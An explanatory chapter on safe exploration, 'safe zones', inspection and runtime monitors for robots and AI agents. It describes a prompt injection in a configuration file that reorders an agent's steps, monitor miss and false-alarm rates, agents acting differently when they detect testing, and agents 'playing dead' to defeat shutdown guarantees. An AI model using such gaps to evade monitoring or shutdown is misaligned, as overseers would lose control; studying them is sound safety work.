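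At ρ = 0.1, the smallest safe zone consists of the dock, the hall, the kitchen and the conservatory. The robot enters the conservatory on 30% of runs, so every 0.1-safe set must contain this trap. The table compares the zone with a set that replaces the conservatory with the patio.

| Property | Requirement | Set with the conservatory | Set with the patio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely left | A random trajectory leaves the set with probability at most 0.1 | Yes (0.1) | No (0.3) |
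| Harmless | Every state meets the safety requirement | Yes | Yes |
| Invariant | From every state in the set, the agent can stay in the set for ever | Yes | Yes |
| Returnable | From every state in the set, the agent can get back to the start without leaving the set | No | Yes |

The set with the patio is better for exploration, but a search for a safe zone returns the other set. Traps help keep the escape probability low, because an agent stuck inside the set can't leave it. The goal on Cohen and colleagues' grid and the cyclist's office are also states that the agent never leaves. The escape probability is the same whether such a state is a destination or a trap, so someone has to know which it is.

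Being rarely left is also a weaker property than invariance. An escape probability covers only H steps from the start state, while invariance covers any number of steps from any state in the set. On the ticket machine, the set without screen b₂ has an escape probability of 0.3, but half of the customers who reach screen b leave the set. However, invariance only requires that actions exist that keep the agent in the set, so an agent that chooses other actions can still leave.

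### Returnability

Many exploration algorithms assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, a property called ergodicity. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored much. A helicopter, for example, can't recover from a crash by itself. They therefore restrict the agent to policies that preserve its ability to return to where it started.

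In their definition, an operator recalls the agent at a random time, and a policy is δ-safe if some return policy then brings the agent home with probability at least δ. If the operator recalls the cleaning robot after it has entered a room, the robot gets back with probability 0.7, so its policy is 0.7-safe at best.

The agent usually doesn't know how its environment works, so Moldovan and Abbeel give it a belief, which is a probability for each possible environment. The same return policy has to work across these environments. Suppose either the upper road or the lower road leads home, with equal probability, and the agent gets stuck if it takes the wrong one. A way home exists in both cases, but the agent has only a 50% chance of picking it.

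Averaging the possible environments into one model can also give the wrong answer. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a rover has to cross a square of unknown height to get home. The height is equally likely to be any of five values, one of which makes the square too steep to climb, so the rover can return with probability 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so a rover that keeps trying is certain to get home. In reality, if the first attempt fails, all the others will too.

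To correct for this, they subtract a penalty each time the agent takes an uncertain action:

penalty(s, a) = Σ E[max(0, p(s, a, s′) − P(s, a, s′))], summed over the next states s′

Here P is the unknown transition probability and p is its average under the belief. For the climb, success and failure each contribute 0.16, so the penalty is 0.32. The estimated chance v of getting home then satisfies v = 0.8 − 0.32 + 0.2v, which gives v = 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method overestimates the risk of getting stuck as 40% instead of 20%. Moldovan and Abbeel report this factor of two for the example.

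The algorithm then has two steps, which it repeats after every move:

1. For each state, find the return policy with the highest penalised chance of getting home.
2. Among the policies whose penalised chance of return is at least δ, find the one that promises to learn the most.

Linear programming solves both steps efficiently. The resulting policy may explore less than the best δ-safe policy, because the penalties exclude some policies that are δ-safe.

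Some compromise of this kind is probably unavoidable, because Moldovan and Abbeel prove that even deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. They start from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy many conditions at once. Each condition requires at least one of three alternatives to hold, such as "A is true", "B is false" or "C is true". In their environment, the way home passes through one stage per condition. At each stage the agent picks one alternative and can continue only if it holds. Under the agent's belief, all combinations of truth values are equally likely, so the agent has some chance of getting home only if some combination satisfies every condition. The difficulty comes from not knowing the environment; in a known one, all the penalties are zero and the two steps are exact.

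Moldovan and Abbeel tested the algorithm on a simulated rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars. The rover took 15,000 steps and could climb slopes of at most 5 degrees. They measured how much the rover learned by the fall in the entropy of its height map, a measure of uncertainty.

| Required chance of return, δ | Fall in entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
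| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover with no safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model without penalties did as badly, even with δ = 0.98. Safe exploration with δ = 0.98 took about 5.9 seconds of computation per step, compared with 1.6 seconds for ordinary exploration.

### Why a set of states may not be enough

Moldovan and Abbeel also argue against defining safety by a list of allowed states or actions. In their counterexample, two policies use the same action to reach the same state, but one is 0.8-safe and the other is certain to end up in a state with no way out. The policies differ in how often they take a risk. For example, if each minute on a cliff path carries a 1% risk of falling, crossing it in one minute may be acceptable, but staying there all day is not.

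This objection doesn't apply if the agent can't leave the set at all. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) builds a set of state-action pairs, which are states together with the actions allowed in them. The paper includes a proof that from every state added for its returnability, a return policy has a non-zero chance of getting back without leaving the enlarged set. If the set is finite and the agent can't leave it, a non-zero chance from every state means that an agent that keeps following the return policy will eventually get back with probability 1.

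### Growing a set from a harmless start

Visit counts give an agent no information about states it has never visited. To explore safely, the agent needs some way to predict whether such a state is harmless.

Suppose a skater needs ice at least 10 cm thick and knows that the thickness changes by at most 1 cm per metre. If her measurement puts the thickness where she stands between 14 and 16 cm, the ice must be thick enough everywhere within 4 metres. She can move to the edge of that circle, measure again and extend the safe area. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turns this idea into an algorithm called SafeMDP.

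SafeMDP starts with a seed, a set of states that the user already knows to be harmless and that the agent can travel between. It then repeats four steps:

1. Classify a state s as harmless if some state s′ in the current set satisfies l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here l(s′) is the lowest plausible safety value at s′, L is the fastest that the value can change with distance, d is the distance and h is the required value.
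2. Add a harmless state to the set only if the agent can reach it from the current set and return through other harmless states.
3. Among the states in the set where a good measurement could show that further states are harmless, choose the one with the most uncertain value.
4. Go there by the shortest harmless path, take a measurement and update the estimates.

The ranges of plausible values come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value at each place from nearby measurements and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. If the model's assumptions hold, the agent has a high probability of never entering a harmful state. The agent also eventually finds every state it could safely reach from the seed, up to a chosen accuracy.

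Step 2 matters as much as step 1. For the skater, thick ice at the bottom of a slippery bank would pass step 1 but fail step 2.

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a simulated rover in a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a steep hill and a crater. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that didn't require a way back soon got stuck without a safe path to its next target. A version that required a way back but ignored slopes drove into the crater, because its map showed Mars as flat. Random exploration also attempted an unsafe move. A version that skipped step 3 and measured whichever harmless place was most uncertain stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

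In the experiment, Turchetta and colleagues used narrower ranges of plausible values than the proof requires, because the wider ranges make the agent very cautious. They chose the narrower ranges to make each iteration safe, rather than the whole run. They also tuned the model to the terrain. The method assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so the guarantee in its current form would not apply on real ground, where wheels slip.

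### Regions of attraction

Robots move through continuous states, such as angles and speeds, and keep moving after the current action ends. Control engineers therefore look for a region of attraction, a set of states from which a given policy always brings the system to a goal without leaving the set. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp et al., 2017) shows how an agent can enlarge such a region while it learns.

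The usual tool is a Lyapunov function, which gives each state a number that is 0 at the goal and positive everywhere else. If every step from a non-goal state with a value of at most c lowers the value, the states with values of at most c form a region of attraction.

For example, suppose a marble at distance x from the bottom of a bowl is at distance 0.5x + 0.5x³ one step later. A marble at 0.8 moves to 0.66 and then to 0.47, while one at 1.1 moves to 1.22 and then to 1.51. If we use x² as the Lyapunov function, its value falls at each step whenever x is between 0 and 1, so for any c between 0 and 1, the distances up to c form a region of attraction.

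If the agent doesn't know exactly how its actions change the state, Berkenkamp and colleagues use the worst plausible next state. They check that the Lyapunov function falls at each point on a grid by enough to cover the gaps between points. The agent then collects data only from states and actions whose worst plausible result lies within the safe region. If it reaches the edge, it switches to the current policy, which brings it back. The new data make the model more accurate, which allows a better policy and a larger safe region.

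Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their method on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to balance upright. The initial model had the wrong mass and no friction, and the motor was too weak to recover from large angles. After 50 data points, the estimated safe region had grown but still lay within the true region of attraction. They plot the regions but don't give their sizes. The pendulum never fell during training. As with SafeMDP, they used narrower uncertainty ranges than the full guarantee requires. Checking a grid of states becomes impractical for a robot with many joints, because the number of points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

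Like a safe zone, a region of attraction is specific to one policy. Berkenkamp and colleagues calculate a new policy's region before relying on that policy, but an escape probability estimated from a log applies only to the policy that produced the log. The 2026 paper *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* also combines a zone with an uncertain model that exploration can improve.

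### Sets built from past successes

The sets most similar to a safe zone consist of states the agent has already visited. Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, keep every state from every run that reached the goal. This is the sampling procedure described earlier, without the failed runs. For each state, they also store the lowest cost of getting from there to the goal in any recorded run.

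Their controller repeats the same task and tries to do it better each time. At every step, it plans N steps ahead, and the plan has to obey all the constraints and end at a state in the set. The controller carries out only the first action and then plans again. It can go through new states as long as it has a plan to get back to a familiar one.

The controller never runs out of acceptable plans. After one step, it can keep the rest of the old plan, which ends at a state in the set, and add the action that a past run took from that state. That action leads to another state in the set, so the extended plan is also acceptable. A similar argument shows that the cost of a run never increases from one run to the next.

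Rosolia and Borrelli tested the controller on a simulated car that had to drive around an obstacle and stop at a goal. The first run took 39 steps, and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. A separate solver that started from the same route also got 16 at best. The first run has to succeed without the controller's help, but it can be slow. Their example is a racing car that follows a fixed path at very low speed.

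A log of visited states doesn't support any of this on its own. Rosolia and Borrelli also need to know that each state led to the goal, which actions led there, and that the same actions will have the same results next time. The last condition fails in a random environment. If a cyclist has crossed an icy bridge ten times without falling, the risk of falling on each crossing could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. *Sample-Based Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Uncertain Systems* (2019) handles randomness by including all the states that disturbances could lead to under the recorded policy. For linear systems, the invariant set then also includes the states in between. *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks* (2019) also constructs sets that stay invariant under disturbances.

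The set also keeps growing. In one of Rosolia and Borrelli's examples, it went from 62 points to 182 over nine runs, and every plan has to end at a point in the set. A further problem for a robot that sees through a camera is that it will almost never see exactly the same image twice.

*LS3* (Wilcox, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) replaces the list of states with a neural network that estimates whether a state belongs to the set. The system first compresses each image into 32 numbers, then trains the network to tell states in successful runs from other states. A state that comes just before a highly rated one also gets a high rating, even if that run later failed. As in Rosolia and Borrelli's method, plans must end in the set. A second network, trained on examples of violations, rules out plans likely to break a constraint.

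Wilcox and colleagues compared LS3 with a version without a safe set and with a different learning method that used a recovery policy to steer away from violations. The table shows averages over training for three simulated tasks, with ten repetitions each.

| Task | Success: LS3 | Success: no safe set | Violations: LS3 | Violations: no safe set | Violations: recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
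| Navigation | 98.8% | 81.8% | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Reaching | 87.0% | 73.6% | 10.2% | 24.7% | 14.2% |
| Pushing blocks | 64.8% | 36.6% | 10.7% | 12.2% | 5.4% |

The safe set raised the success rate on every task. It also clearly reduced violations on the first two, but the difference on the pushing task is within the margin of error. On that task, LS3 broke constraints about twice as often as the method with a recovery policy. Wilcox and colleagues explain that the recovery method succeeded less often and so spent less time near the places where violations happen. That may be part of the reason, but the recovery method, which succeeded on 46.6% of pushing runs, also had fewer violations per success (about 0.12, compared with 0.17 for LS3).

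Wilcox and colleagues call a state safe if the agent is confident that it can complete the task from there, because it could then avoid violating constraints by repeating what it did before. The violation rates show how far this falls short of guaranteeing safety when the agent has to learn the model, the safe set and the constraints from images.

All these experiments are from 2012 to 2021, so they are better evidence of how the methods work than of what current systems can do.

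### Using a safe zone as a starting region

A user may have a safe zone from an older policy and want to train a better policy. The old escape probability no longer applies once the agent starts to explore. If the agent takes a random action on 5% of steps, the drift bound from the previous section allows an escape probability of 0.05 to rise to 0.69 over 20 steps. Inspectors' findings about each state still hold as long as the environment stays the same.

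The zone could therefore supply the seed for a method such as SafeMDP. It is small enough to inspect, and a policy with a good record has already used most of it. But the seed also has to be returnable, so the user should prune the zone first:

1. Remove every state that fails the inspection.
2. In each remaining state, allow only actions whose possible results all stay in the set.
3. Remove every state from which the allowed actions can't lead back to the start.
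4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

For the cleaning robot, step 2 forbids the patio because it is outside the zone. Step 3 removes the conservatory from the zone, and the next round forbids the robot to go there. The dock, the hall and the kitchen remain. The old policy would leave this set on 40% of runs, but the new agent can't because the actions that lead out are forbidden. The robot can then try to add the patio, which is harmless and has a way back.

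Pruning produces an end component. A large one is a drawback when the goal is a small core, but it gives the agent more room to explore.

Pruning requires knowing what each action can lead to. The trajectories in Cohen and colleagues' setting contain only states, so the user needs a model or a log that also includes actions. Even a long log may miss rare outcomes.

### Using it to trigger a recovery policy

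The agent could also explore freely inside the zone and switch to a recovery policy when it is about to leave. In the method of Berkenkamp and colleagues, the current policy can take over anywhere in its region of attraction. The old policy is the obvious recovery policy for a safe zone, but its escape probability applies only to runs from the start state, and the agent may switch to it from a different state.

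The visit probabilities give a limit for other states. If the old policy passes through s with probability p(s), and at most a fraction ρ of all its runs escape F, then

Pr[escape F, given a visit to s] ≤ ρ / p(s)

With ρ = 0.05, the limit is 0.1 for a state that half of the old runs visited. For a state that 5% or fewer of them visited, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. The limit also covers only the steps that the old policy had left when it reached the state. Exploration tends to take the agent to states that the old policy rarely visited, so handing over early, at a state it visited often, is safer than waiting until the edge of the zone.

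Once the agent has left the zone, there may be no data on how the old policy performs, so the user needs a recovery policy and separate evidence that it works. A learned recovery policy doesn't always help. When Wilcox and colleagues added one to an ordinary learning method, violations fell from 0.6% to 0.1% on the navigation task, hardly changed on the reaching task and rose from 3.3% to 5.4% on the pushing task.

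The trigger can also be wrong. It would call the cleaning robot back from the patio, which is harmless, but do nothing when the robot drove into the conservatory. Pruning the zone first avoids the second problem. The next section covers alarms on a policy that has finished training.

### Using it to limit new behaviour

The user can limit how often the agent leaves the zone instead of forbidding it to leave. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can also limit the probability of leaving a set chosen in advance. In the cyclist's town, suppose the set is home, the bridge, the square and the office, and the limit is 0.25. If she heads for the bridge with probability x, her escape probability is 1 − 0.9x, so x must be at least 0.83, and she can try the park on at most one morning in six.

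The limit applies to each run, so escapes add up during training. A limit of 0.01 still allows an average of 100 escapes in 10,000 runs.

Rosolia and Borrelli's rule is a looser way to use a zone, since it requires only that every plan end in the set. The rule needs a set in which every state has a recorded route to the goal. Finding SafeZone produces such a set if the user gives it only successful runs, because it always adds complete trajectories. The set could be much smaller than one that keeps every successful run. The threshold procedure can't replace Finding SafeZone, because it may keep a frequently visited state but drop its only route to the goal. As before, the guarantee holds only if the environment is known and deterministic.

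A user who quotes an escape probability has to measure it again after each change of policy. For 100 successive policies and ρ = 0.05, the test that allows no escapes needs 149 runs per policy, or 14,900 in all, to keep the total chance of error at 5%. The agent also has to run each new policy to test it, so a dangerous escape may happen during the test.

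## What a safe zone guarantees in deployment

An escape probability limits how often a policy does something unusual. To limit how often it does harm, one can split the harmful runs into those that leave the set F and those that stay inside it:

Pr[harm] ≤ Δ(F) + Pr[harm while inside F]

The first term counts every run that leaves F as harmful, so it may overestimate the harm from those runs but never underestimates it. The second term can be large even when the escape probability is small. If the lorries at the bridge injured the cyclist on one crossing in ten, about 8% of her rides would end in injury without leaving her safe zone. A ρ-safe set therefore gives no limit on harm until someone has checked the states inside it. If inspectors correctly find every state in F harmless, the second term is 0 and at most a fraction ρ of runs cause harm.

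### What inspection adds

Suppose the robotic arm on the production line that Cohen and colleagues describe assembles each electric heater in 20 steps. A badly assembled heater may catch fire months later. The arm has 100,000 possible states, and a zone of 500 states has an escape probability of 0.02. At ten minutes per state, one person could inspect the zone in 83 hours but would need more than eight working years to inspect every state.

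The factory could get the same bound with less work, and without inspecting any states, by picking 149 finished heaters at random and testing each one thoroughly. If none is dangerous, the share of dangerous heaters is below 2% with 95% confidence.

The zone is still useful because it shows which heaters might be dangerous. The factory can hold back the 2% whose assembly left the zone. While building the others, the arm stayed in states that inspectors found harmless, so if the inspectors are right, none of the heaters on sale is dangerous. Testing a random sample would only estimate what fraction of heaters are dangerous, so the factory would not know which ones to hold back.

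Inspectors can be wrong, though. Suppose a state that passed inspection still causes harm with probability up to h on each visit. A run of H steps visits H + 1 states, counting repeats, so

Pr[harm while inside F] ≤ (H + 1) · h

Keeping this below 1 in 10,000 with H = 20 requires h to be below about 1 in 210,000. Testing a state 100 times without a fault shows only that h is below 3%, so inspectors need stronger evidence than repeated trials, such as a mechanical limit on the arm's force that rules out the fault.

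### Harmful sequences of harmless states

Even a perfect inspection of each state can miss harm that comes from a combination of states. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that turns on the stove to boil water and then goes to fetch a parcel. Neither action is dangerous on its own, but if the robot stays away too long, the pot may boil dry and start a fire. An inspector who checked "stove on" and "robot at the front door" separately would approve both.

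Wang and colleagues solve this by putting the relevant history into the state. Each state records whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen and whether it has been away longer than the limit. The dangerous combination is then a single state, which an inspector can reject. Three yes-or-no facts give at most eight states, but each additional fact can double that number.

The order of states can matter too. *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) tested a monitor on a company's AI agent for finding software vulnerabilities, in which a language model decides what to do and calls software tools to do it. The agent normally analyses some code, runs it to verify its findings and then writes a report. In a simulated attack, hidden instructions in a configuration file made it write the report before verifying its findings. A safe zone made of these stages would raise no alarm,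 because the agent visited only its usual stages.

One remedy is to include transitions in the set as well as states. The run with the swapped order would then escape, because it contains two unusual transitions, from analysis to report and from report to verification. The guarantee in Finding SafeZone still holds, with size now counting transitions too, because the proof treats a trajectory as a set and doesn't depend on what the elements are. A zone of 500 states could have up to 250,000 transitions to inspect, although most processes use far fewer. Adding transitions would not catch the unattended stove, which is dangerous only after a certain time.

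Inspectors can also misjudge the total risk when they combine small risks. According to *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), methods that assume errors are independent can severely underestimate the risk when an agent chains several tools.

Suppose two filters each miss 1% of the passwords in a text. If their errors are independent, both will miss a given password one time in 10,000, but if they fail on the same unusual passwords, both will miss it one time in 100.

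### The zone as an alarm

Besides inspecting the zone in advance, the factory can sound an alarm whenever the arm leaves it. If the factory makes 10,000 heaters a day and the escape probability is 0.02, the alarm sounds about 200 times a day. If one heater in 10,000 is dangerous and all the danger arises outside the zone, one of those alarms is real, so the alarm's precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.5%.

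The table shows how this changes with the escape probability if each alarm takes five minutes to check.

| Escape probability | Alarms per day | Hours of checking per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 500 | 42 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 200 | 17 | 0.5% |
| 0.005 | 50 | 4 | 2% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 0.8 | 10% |

An alarm with a precision of 0.5% is still useful, because checking the 200 heaters it flags each day finds one dangerous heater a day, while checking 200 at random would find one only every 50 days. In general, if all harm lies outside the zone, checking alarms finds 1/Δ(F) times as many harmful runs as checking the same number of runs at random. However, operators who have dismissed 199 false alarms may also dismiss the real one.

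Reaching the lower rows of the table requires a larger zone, and their figures hold only if the added states are harmless. If half the danger arises inside the zone, precision halves, and a dangerous heater goes on sale without an alarm every other day. The factory should therefore inspect states before adding them. It can start with those that cause the most alarms. If a few unusual but harmless states account for 150 of the 200 daily alarms, adding them cuts the checking time to about four hours. This works less well if almost every alarm comes from a different state.

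### What happens after an alarm

A heater can stay in a storeroom until someone examines it, so the alarm always comes in time. A driverless car can't pause for an examination, and Cohen and colleagues note that in extreme weather it may drift out of its lane before its sensors trigger a response.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) lists three possible responses: stopping the task (a drone might hover in place), handing control to a person, or falling back on behaviour from past safe runs. Each can fail. For example, stopping is dangerous in a fast lane, and a person needs time to understand the situation.

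Suppose every state inside the zone is harmless. Let e be the share of escapes in which the first state outside already does harm, and let f be the share in which the response fails. Then

Pr[harm] ≤ Δ(F) · (e + f)

With Δ(F) = 0.02, e = 0.01 and f = 0.02, at most 6 runs in 10,000 cause harm, compared with 200 if there is no response. But the user has to measure e and f on real escapes. Showing that f is at most 2% takes 149 successful responses in a row, and seeing that many escapes takes about 7,450 runs. As with recovery policies during learning, a low escape probability is no evidence that the response works.

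The backward calculation gives the probability of leaving the zone soon from each state inside it, so an alarm can sound while the agent is still inside if that probability gets too high. ProbGuard, a monitor that Wang and colleagues built, does something similar, but it estimates the risk of reaching states that an expert has labelled unsafe rather than states outside a zone. It learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

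The warning method was tested in seven simulated driving scenarios that led to a collision or a broken traffic law. With a threshold of 0.3, it gave a warning in all seven and no false alarms on a separate set of safe runs. The earliest warning came 15.8 seconds ahead, but three came less than a second ahead. One of those three came only 0.01 seconds ahead, which would have been too late because each check took about 0.1 seconds. Raising the threshold to 0.7 increased the longest warning time to 38.7 seconds, but it also raised the false-alarm rate on safe runs to 100%.

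The choice of response mattered as much in their tests on a simulated household agent. Without a monitor, 40.6% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 59.4% of its tasks. Stopping the agent at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe runs to 2.6%, but the agent completed only 10.4% of its tasks. When a warning was added to the agent's instructions at the same threshold instead, 14.1% of runs were unsafe and the agent completed 47.7% of its tasks.

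Software agents can also undo their last few steps. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to detect errors in an agent's run and identify the first faulty step, so that the agent can go back and try again. The model correctly identified and described that step in only 54% of test cases. Some actions, such as sending an email, also can't be undone.

### Error rates of monitors for AI agents

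TraceAegis is the closest of these monitors to a safe zone, because it learns what is normal from ordinary runs and flags departures. It sorts the agent's tools into levels by the order in which the agent uses them, then splits each run into short sequences. In a medical example, a run that consults both orthopedics and psychiatry becomes two sequences, so the order of the two departments doesn't matter. A language model then summarises when each sequence is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. TraceAegis flags a new run if it contains an unknown sequence or if a known one doesn't fit the circumstances. A safe zone made of tools would miss the second kind of departure, such as the agent sending a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

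TrajAD was trained on correct runs into which another model had inserted mistakes, such as a wrong tool or a pointless loop. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) used rules that didn't come from recorded runs and applied them to logs of agents under attack.

The table gives the monitors' published detection rates and the number of false alarms to expect in 10,000 normal runs. The false-alarm figures for TraceAegis and TrajAD are calculated from their published precision and detection rates, with half of the test runs abnormal. The tests used different tasks, so the table can't be used to rank the monitors.

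| Monitor | Abnormal runs flagged | False alarms per 10,000 normal runs |
|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis, best result on the medical agent | 96% | About 330 |
| TrajAD | 82% | About 1,700 |
| *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* | 70% of successful attacks | About 2,900 |

Precision on a balanced test can be very misleading when abnormal runs are rare. In the test, 97% of TraceAegis's alarms were real, but only about 0.3% would be if one run in 10,000 were abnormal. In the company trial, it detected 132 of 140 planted changes to the agent's sequence of steps, but that rate doesn't measure false alarms.

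Other measures can hide the same problem. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that flags agents stuck in loops. On a coding agent, its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, was 0.904. But its lift was only 1.02, which normally means that flagged runs failed just 2% more often than runs overall. These figures imply that at least 80% of the test runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored almost as well. A stricter setting produced no false alarms but detected only 11.3% of failures.

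Many alarms also come late. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the rules raised an alarm before the final harmful action in 52% of successful attacks, raised one at that action in 18%, and raised none in 30%. The early alarms typically came one action before the final harmful one. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which studied harm that an agent spreads over several steps, the monitors that focused on the agent's actions placed their first flag within the harmful part of the run in only 33–50% of harmful runs.

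### How the guarantee fails

Some failures change the number of alarms, but others leave no sign in the alarm log.

| Failure | Example | Sign in the alarm log |
|---|---|---|
| The environment changes how the arm moves | Screws from a new supplier often jam | More alarms |
| The environment makes a usual state harmful | A worn clamp damages cables | None |
| The policy changes | The factory retrains the arm | Often a jump after the update |
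| The state description is too coarse | A gentle and a crushing grip count as one state | None |
| The test sample differs from real use | The tests used only new parts | Often too many alarms from the first day |
| A state inside the zone was always harmful | Inspectors overlooked a loose wire | None |

With 10,000 runs a day and an escape probability of 0.02, the number of alarms should stay between about 172 and 228 on most days. If the escape probability rises to 0.03, there will be about 300 alarms a day, and the factory's staff will notice within a day. A small workshop with 100 runs a day would need about 18 days of data to distinguish the same rise clearly from chance. A sudden fall in alarms is also suspicious, because a broken sensor may keep reporting the same normal state.

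To find failures that trigger no alarm, the factory needs to examine some heaters from runs that stayed inside the zone. If it examines 2,995 and finds none dangerous, then at most 1 in 1,000 such heaters is dangerous, with 95% confidence. It should also check the assembly log of every heater that later causes a fire. Even one fire caused by a run that never left the zone shows that the inspection or the state description was wrong.

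Before a planned policy update, the drift bound can put an upper limit on the change in escape probability, but it doesn't cover harm inside the zone. A retrained arm may visit the same states in a new order or spend more time in a state that is only slightly risky.

An AI agent may also behave differently in a test because it can detect that it is being tested. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, point out that no safety guarantee carries over from testing to deployment if the policy can distinguish the two with certainty. This limit also applies to an escape probability from test runs.

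### Other kinds of guarantee

If the environment is known, model checking can bound the probability of harm without inspecting a zone or collecting test runs. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) does this for neural networks that control a machine. The user supplies a model of the environment, a list of failure states and the probability of each fault. In the paper's experiments, the fault was an action running twice, with probability 0.2.

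A machine's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so their algorithm groups them into boxes. It splits a box wherever the network would choose different actions, then calculates the highest failure probability that any point in the box could have. The resulting bound covers every starting point, including those that testing would miss. But on two simple balancing tasks, the algorithm reached a horizon of only 7 steps, while training runs lasted up to 1,000. Even that short horizon took up to 225,000 boxes and 50 minutes of computation.

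The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes how to apply model checking to language-model agents, using states that record the task, the agent's memory and its past tool calls. It cites ProbGuard as a way to learn the transition probabilities from recorded runs with a statistical guarantee. However, the experiments by Wang and colleagues used only 30 runs per scenario, too few for that guarantee to apply. An error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would have required at least 185 runs for driving and 530 for the household agent.

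Scenario optimisation needs only a sample of runs. It picks the best design that works for every run in the sample. For example, an engineer might record the arm's highest force in each of 999 runs and set an alarm at the highest value. A new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it exceeds the alarm level with probability at most 1 in 1,000. More generally, by the same argument as for the sampling procedure, if at most d of the N sampled runs determine the design, a new run violates it with an average probability of at most d/(N + 1). The alarm level depends on one run, but in a process with 500 states, up to 500 runs may determine the safe zone. The engineer would then need about 25,000 runs for a bound of 0.02.

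*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) also works without a model. It uses sampled runs labelled safe or unsafe to identify regions of states and bound the probability of unsafe behaviour in them.

Conformal prediction is a way to set an alarm threshold. Suppose a monitor scores how unusual each run looks, and an engineer has the scores of 199 successful runs. If she sets the threshold at the 190th lowest score, a new successful run exceeds it with probability at most 10/200, or 5%. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) and *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) use this method to limit the chance of a false alarm at any point in a successful run. The limit holds even if the score is meaningless, so it doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch failures.

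*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* instead limits how often a monitor fails to warn of an unsafe run, using examples that a person has marked as unsafe. If 10% of runs would be unsafe and the user accepts that 1% of all runs will be unsafe without a warning, the monitor may miss one unsafe run in ten. Lowering the miss rate can cause more false alarms.

Like an escape probability, these limits hold only if future runs resemble the sample. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) warns that worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in the surroundings or the operator's behaviour can break the guarantee. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that the scores of successful robot runs remained stable on tasks outside the calibration sample. This is encouraging, but it does not guarantee that scores will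 remain stable on other tasks.

Gunter and colleagues ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown will still do so in a slightly different environment. Their "safe states", such as being switched off, are states the agent can never leave. They show that if every policy whose reward is within ε of the best possible shuts down within N steps on average, then in a sufficiently similar environment every policy within ε/2 of the best shuts down within N + 1 steps on average, provided it doesn't "play dead". This result requires a known reward function and a nearly optimal agent. A second result, which covers language models, requires neither and limits how quickly the probability of shutdown can fall as the inputs change.

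An agent plays dead if it enters a state that looks almost exactly like shutdown but from which it can restart. Gunter and colleagues show that adding such a state can destroy the guarantee even if it changes the environment by an arbitrarily small amount. A safe zone has the same weakness if its state description is too coarse. For example, if the log records both states as "off", an agent that plays dead never leaves the zone.

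| Method | What the user needs | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe zone with inspected states | Runs that resemble future use, and a correct inspection | Harmful runs |
| Model checking, as in Bacci and Parker | Models of the environment and its faults | Failures within a few steps, from any starting point |
| Scenario optimisation | Independent runs, few of which determine the design | Runs that violate the design |
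| Conformal prediction from successful runs | Successful runs that resemble future ones | False alarms on successful runs |
| First result of Gunter and colleagues | A known reward, a nearly optimal agent that doesn't play dead, and a similar environment | Average time until shutdown |
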